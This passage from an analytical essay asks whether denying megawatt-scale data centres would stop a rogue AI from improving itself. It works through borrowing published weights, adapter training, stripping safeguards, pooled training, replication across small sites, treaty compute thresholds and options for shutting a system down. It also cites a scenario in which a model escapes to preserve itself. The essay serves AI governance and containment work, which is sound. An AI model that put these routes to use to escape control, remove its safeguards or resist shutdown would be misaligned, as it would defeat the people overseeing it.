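The slower rates mostly come from smaller models, as Gundlach and colleagues would expect, but the estimates also cover different periods and measure different things. Better post-training raises benchmark scores, for example, but doesn't affect measures of pretraining efficiency. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, and the figure in their row is right only if the two gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for at most a threefold gain from data and ran no data experiments, so they may have underestimated what small developers gain. Their 352-fold figure also depends on extrapolating a trend from very small models across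 several orders of magnitude.

A single H100 server can do 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 47 days, so a 20-kilowatt site today is large enough to get the full benefit that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023. It would not benefit from newer methods whose advantages appear only in runs of 10^25 FLOP or more.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that scale makes only a small difference to a company improving its algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. In an invented example, a company trains its 2026 model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about threefold. At the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the gain from the new methods is 2.5-fold. The difference is small because the budget only tripled between the two models.

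A rogue system on 20 kilowatts could borrow methods that a large company had developed, but it would be using them at a scale hundreds of times smaller, where they might help much less. It could instead develop methods that work at its own scale, but it would be able to run few experiments to find them.

### Old capabilities and new ones

Efficiency gains also help large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone do more with the same budget, so the largest spenders can reach abilities that nobody has had before.

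Suppose some ability requires 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. A year on 20 kilowatts of Rubin servers supplies about a 300th of that. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would close the gap in slightly more than three years, and gains of 2.1-fold a year in nearly eight. By then, a large developer applying the same methods to its own budget would have moved well ahead, so the small site would keep reaching capabilities that large sites already had.

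The lead can shrink where extra ability stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues cite handwritten digit recognition, which classifiers had effectively mastered by the early 2000s. But even a small lead can remain valuable in direct competition, such as between an attacker and a defender.

Their basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms and that nobody uses a model trained by someone else. Dropping the first two assumptions favours large developers, which have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. Dropping the third favours small developers, because when a company releases a model's weights, anyone with enough memory gets its abilities without having to pretrain a model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, matched the closed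 models of six to seven months earlier. A small site would have to wait years to pretrain an equally capable model itself.

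## Does denying megawatt-scale sites stop a rogue system from improving itself?

For now, keeping a rogue system out of megawatt-scale sites would stop it from pretraining a leading model from scratch, but not from specialising, removing its safeguards or switching to a stronger model that someone else has published.

### The denial argument

The case for denial rests on four premises:

1. An AI system can improve itself only through large training runs.
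2. Large training runs need sites that draw at least a megawatt.
3. Such sites are few and easy to see.
4. Governments and site owners can therefore keep a rogue system from using them.

If all four hold, a rogue system stays about as capable as it was when it escaped.

Electricity is an attractive point of control because a large data centre needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, whereas software can cross a border in minutes. Controls on power therefore work best against activities that depend on large, concentrated facilities. Several kinds of self-improvement are among the activities they are least effective against, because these need few resources, can be scattered across sites or are hard to tell apart from ordinary computing.

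A megawatt limit is also much looser than the small power budget. A system just below the limit could use nearly 1,000 kilowatts, fifty times as much as a system with two servers. The table shows how long each activity takes at both power levels. The pretraining times assume Rubin accelerators, and the reinforcement learning times assume older chips.

| Activity | Kind of improvement | At 20 kW | Just under 1 MW | Effect of a megawatt limit |
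|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a small model's refusals | Shedding safeguards | About a minute | About a minute | Misses it |
| Training an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens | Specialising | About 11 hours | Minutes | Misses it |
| Running a published model with 2.8 trillion weights | Switching to a stronger model | Fits on one server | Many copies | Misses it |
| Reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 with LoRA | Specialising | 3 days, if the model fits in memory | 1.5 hours | Misses it |
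| Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Becoming more able in general | 9 months | 5 days | Slows it slightly |
| Reinforcement learning with 3.75 per cent of 10^26 FLOP | Becoming more able in general | 19 years | 4.5 months | Slows it |
| Training experiments of 4,000 GPU-hours each | Research towards a successor | 24 a year | 1,200 a year | Slows it |
| Pretraining with 10^25 FLOP | Building a stronger successor | 30 years | 7 months | Slows it |
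| Pretraining with 10^26 FLOP | Building a stronger successor | 300 years | 6 years | Stops it, at today's efficiency |

A rogue system can specialise itself and remove its safeguards using so little power that even a 20-kilowatt limit would not stop it. Neither form of self-improvement needs a large training run.

Gains in general ability are harder to judge. Small adapter runs have not clearly produced them, but longer reinforcement learning has. A system with one or two servers lacks the hardware for a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but a megawatt limit would not stop it from acquiring enough. The limit matters more for the larger runs that leading companies probably now carry out.

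The argument applies best when the system tries to build a stronger successor from scratch. After six years of pretraining, the new model would probably be far behind everyone else's. But a strong model may need much less compute than 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

### Borrowed pretraining

The main weakness of the denial argument is that a rogue system does not have to do its own pretraining. When a company pretrains a stronger model at a large site and publishes the weights, the rogue system can download them, run the new model in place of its own and train an adapter for its task.

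Starting from a downloaded model spares a rogue system the computing needed to train one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure, taken from public data, of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Rubin servers drawing 20 kilowatts would need about 15 years to do that much arithmetic, but anyone can download the finished model. Hosting a downloaded model takes memory more than power, and a single DGX B300 can hold even Kimi K3 in 4-bit form.

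How soon a rogue system would gain from newly published models depends on where it starts. If it is an open-weight model, it could switch as soon as a better one appears. A frontier model that escaped from a leading company would have to wait for published models to catch up. If the gap of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index persists, published models would overtake it in roughly half a year, at least in cybersecurity. After that, it could improve as fast as companies publish better models.

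A system that switches to another model would have to train a new adapter each time, because an adapter's matrices fit only the model they were trained with. It could reuse its tools, notes and training examples, but it's unclear whether fine-tuning on those examples would reliably pass on the old system's aims. After the switch, a more capable system would be running on the same hardware, perhaps pursuing the same ends. For anyone trying to contain it, that matters more than whether replacing itself with another company's model counts as self-improvement.

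If a rogue system borrows its improvements, their pace depends largely on what developers decide to publish, and developers cannot reverse those decisions. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public.

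### Where a proposed treaty draws the line

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They think the risk of human extinction is high enough to justify a halt that could last decades. Their purpose is broader than containing one escaped system, but we can see from their numbers how low they think a limit on computing has to be.

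The draft would require every cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s to move into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which together draw about 20 kilowatts, or a fiftieth of a megawatt, so the threshold matches the small power budget.

The draft also limits individual training runs. The table shows how quickly two sites could reach each threshold, using Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

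| Rule in the draft agreement | Threshold | 16 H100s, 20 kW | 800 H100s, 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 1.5 days |
| Ban on all training | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 15 days |

A site at the megawatt line could finish a prohibited run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues set their limit for unmonitored chips at 16 H100s partly because the same run would take two years on that many, which is long enough to make it impractical. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, few of whom own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they expected a lower limit to be even harder to enforce. They say the limit might still have to fall to eight.

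Yet even this strict proposal would leave most adapter training unrestricted. Training an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thirty-sixth of the amount that would require approval. Scher and colleagues think training on this scale probably poses little risk when governments also restrict AI research. Longer reinforcement learning would exceed the proposal's limits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75 per cent as much computing as its pretraining, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold above which further training would be banned.

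They do worry that a major innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could undermine the agreement, perhaps with little warning. Ordinary progress would undermine it more slowly. They assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. After three years, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip to give the same protection. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

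The draft limits computing capacity and memory instead of kilowatts, so it becomes stricter as hardware improves. A DGX B300 draws less power than two H100 servers, but it has the computing capacity of about 18 H100s and almost twice the permitted memory. It would therefore have to go into a monitored facility, whereas a 20-kilowatt limit would not cover it. The memory rule also restricts which borrowed models an unmonitored cluster could hold. Its maximum of 1,280 gigabytes is enough for the 4-bit weights of GLM-5.2 but not for those of Kimi K3.

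Pooled training also challenges the premise that large runs need large sites. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run over the internet, which produced a model of 72 billion weights from 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, most with a single server of eight B200s, so the contributing hardware drew roughly 250 kilowatts. The servers trained separately for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so the slow connections wasted only about 5 per cent of the time. *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run on 330 mostly consumer machines, which was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". The scale is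 still modest, however. The Covenant model took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. At the same pace, that pool would need more than 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Finding the sites and switching them off

The largest AI campuses are impossible to hide, but a one-megawatt site, which holds about 800 H100s, may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 10,000 chips, which draw about 12.5 megawatts, relatively easy to find, but say it is unclear whether investigators could reliably find sites with 1,000. The premise that the sites are few and visible is therefore sound for campuses of tens or hundreds of megawatts but doubtful for sites near the one-megawatt limit.

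Some electricity rules already apply to facilities below a megawatt. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. In Canada, the provincial electricity company Hydro-Québec has special terms for blockchain computing that start at 50 kilowatts. These rules could help a government build a register of large computing sites, though an energy report does not show whether a site is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated.

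Large data centres serve many customers, so keeping a rogue system off one means identifying which account or job belongs to the system, even if the site's location is known. Cutting the power avoids that problem but also stops everyone else's work, possibly including that of hospitals and banks.

The options are worse if the system has already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice. The country could try to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons set off in space, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or remove it from infected machines.

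Vermeer finds that nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and AI tools are all unreliable ways to stop a rogue AI. Exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough pulse might take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack. Buildings would shield many computers, and damage to the power grid could harm people more than the AI. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and even a complete shutdown would contain the system without removing it. The AI tools are speculative and could get out of control.

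Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, because the paper covers only responses that could work worldwide. It does mention them as a better choice than an electromagnetic pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. The paper is therefore evidence against relying on a late response to a system that has spread worldwide, but it does not show that denying known sites would fail. Its conclusion that prevention matters most gives some support to controls put in place before an escape.

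METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, considered in 2024 how a rogue system might spread. Drawing on that analysis, Barnett describes systems that could obtain computing resources, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Barnett adds that some systems might replicate widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. Replication still matters for a power limit, because fifty 20-kilowatt sites together use a megawatt although each is far below the limit. Training one model across all of them would require the pooling methods described above, but separate copies can run and train their own adapters with hardly any connection between them.

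Barnett's main reason for acting early is that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Governments can monitor large training sites at a tolerable cost, but once a dangerous model exists they would have to monitor every cluster that could hold it. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. A rogue system able to do serious AI research would meet that definition, so by this reasoning a limit on large sites would come too late for it. Barnett also co-wrote the draft agreement, so the two papers don't support this view independently.

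### What the limit would still achieve

Someone who favours a megawatt limit could accept all this and still argue that the limit keeps a rogue system weak compared with everyone else. Legitimate developers would keep training at sites hundreds of times larger. A rogue system that depends on published models stays months behind the best closed ones, and network defenders could use those stronger models against it.

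This reply works where the outcome depends on relative ability, as it often does in cybersecurity. It is weaker where a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, because an attack may be cheap and defence very difficult. The reply also depends on legitimate developers continuing to advance, and as they do, they may publish stronger models that the rogue system can borrow. A limit on the rogue system alone would leave that supply open. A general halt like the one in the draft agreement would cut it off, but would also stop the defenders' lead from growing.

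A small power budget also limits how many copies can run and how fast they work. If each agent processed text as fast as GPT-5.3 Codex did in *PostTrainBench*, and the chips ran at 5 per cent of their peak, a server with eight H100s running GLM-5.2 could support about six agents. Two servers could support about 12, a one-megawatt site about 600 and the New Carlisle campus more than 600,000. Better software would raise all of these numbers without changing the ratios much.

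Limiting a rogue system to a dozen agents instead of hundreds of thousands matters for any project that can be split into parallel tasks, including AI research. This is probably the most dependable benefit of denying large sites, because electricity still limits how much work the copies can do, even if a published model makes each one more capable. The benefit is smaller if the system can spread to many sites, since the limit applies to each site and not to their total.

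Hosting the best published models may also become harder. Falcon 180B, one of the largest downloadable models in 2023, had 180 billion weights, while Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion, more than fifteen times as many. Over roughly the same period, the memory of an eight-accelerator NVIDIA server grew less than fourfold, from 640 gigabytes to 2.3 terabytes. At about 0.52 bytes per weight, 2.3 terabytes can hold 4.4 trillion weights, with no space left for the text being processed. A model 60 per cent larger than Kimi K3 would therefore not fit on a single server of this kind, even in 4-bit form.

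A rogue system could respond by using a smaller model. GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3, but it got about two-thirds as far in the simulated network attack. Smaller models also improve over time, so the system would lag further behind the frontier but could still get better. Money may be a tighter constraint than electricity. A system that has to pay for its own hardware needs an income, and it would compete for work with businesses that can legally rent stronger models.

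### Whether a rogue system would want to improve itself

All of this concerns what a rogue system could do. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. The usual argument that AI threatens people is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, that it would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever the goal was, and that nobody knows how to reliably give it the right one. Salib points out that an AI that builds a more capable AI would face the same threat from it.

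Salib gives the example of a system built to make paper clips that creates a stronger system and gives it an exact copy of its own goal. If that goal rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the new system gains by eliminating the old one, which competes with it for steel. The two systems could avoid this conflict by sharing a single measure of success, but Salib argues that such arrangements do not remove the other difficulties of alignment. Words such as "want" and "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-directed system would act, and the argument does not depend on the system having feelings.

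The argument depends on the order in which a system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. A system that can improve itself but cannot recognise the danger would go ahead, and one that can already align its successor could do so safely. Salib expects most systems to fall in between and prefer to wait, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger, while alignment remains difficult even for people.

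One objection is that people also recognise the danger but keep building stronger AI because they fear rivals will do so first. Salib replies that AI systems may find it easier than people to cooperate and avoid such a race, citing work in algorithmic game theory. That reply does not help much with a lone rogue system whose rivals are human companies. Those companies would keep building stronger models even if the rogue system held back, so restraint would not protect it from more capable AI. Salib's argument is also theoretical and is not based on experiments with systems that could improve themselves.

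A system that was reluctant to improve itself, as Salib predicts, might still escape control, and that reluctance could be part of the reason. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which a model judges that designing its own successor is too risky and instead escapes to preserve itself.

Salib's argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of improvement than to others. Pretraining a successor would be risky for the system, as would switching to a published model, because strangers chose how to train that model. An adapter is much safer, since the system can keep its original weights, test the change on a copy and remove the adapter if the result behaves badly. The reluctance Salib describes would therefore do least to prevent specialising with adapters, which a megawatt limit also fails to stop.
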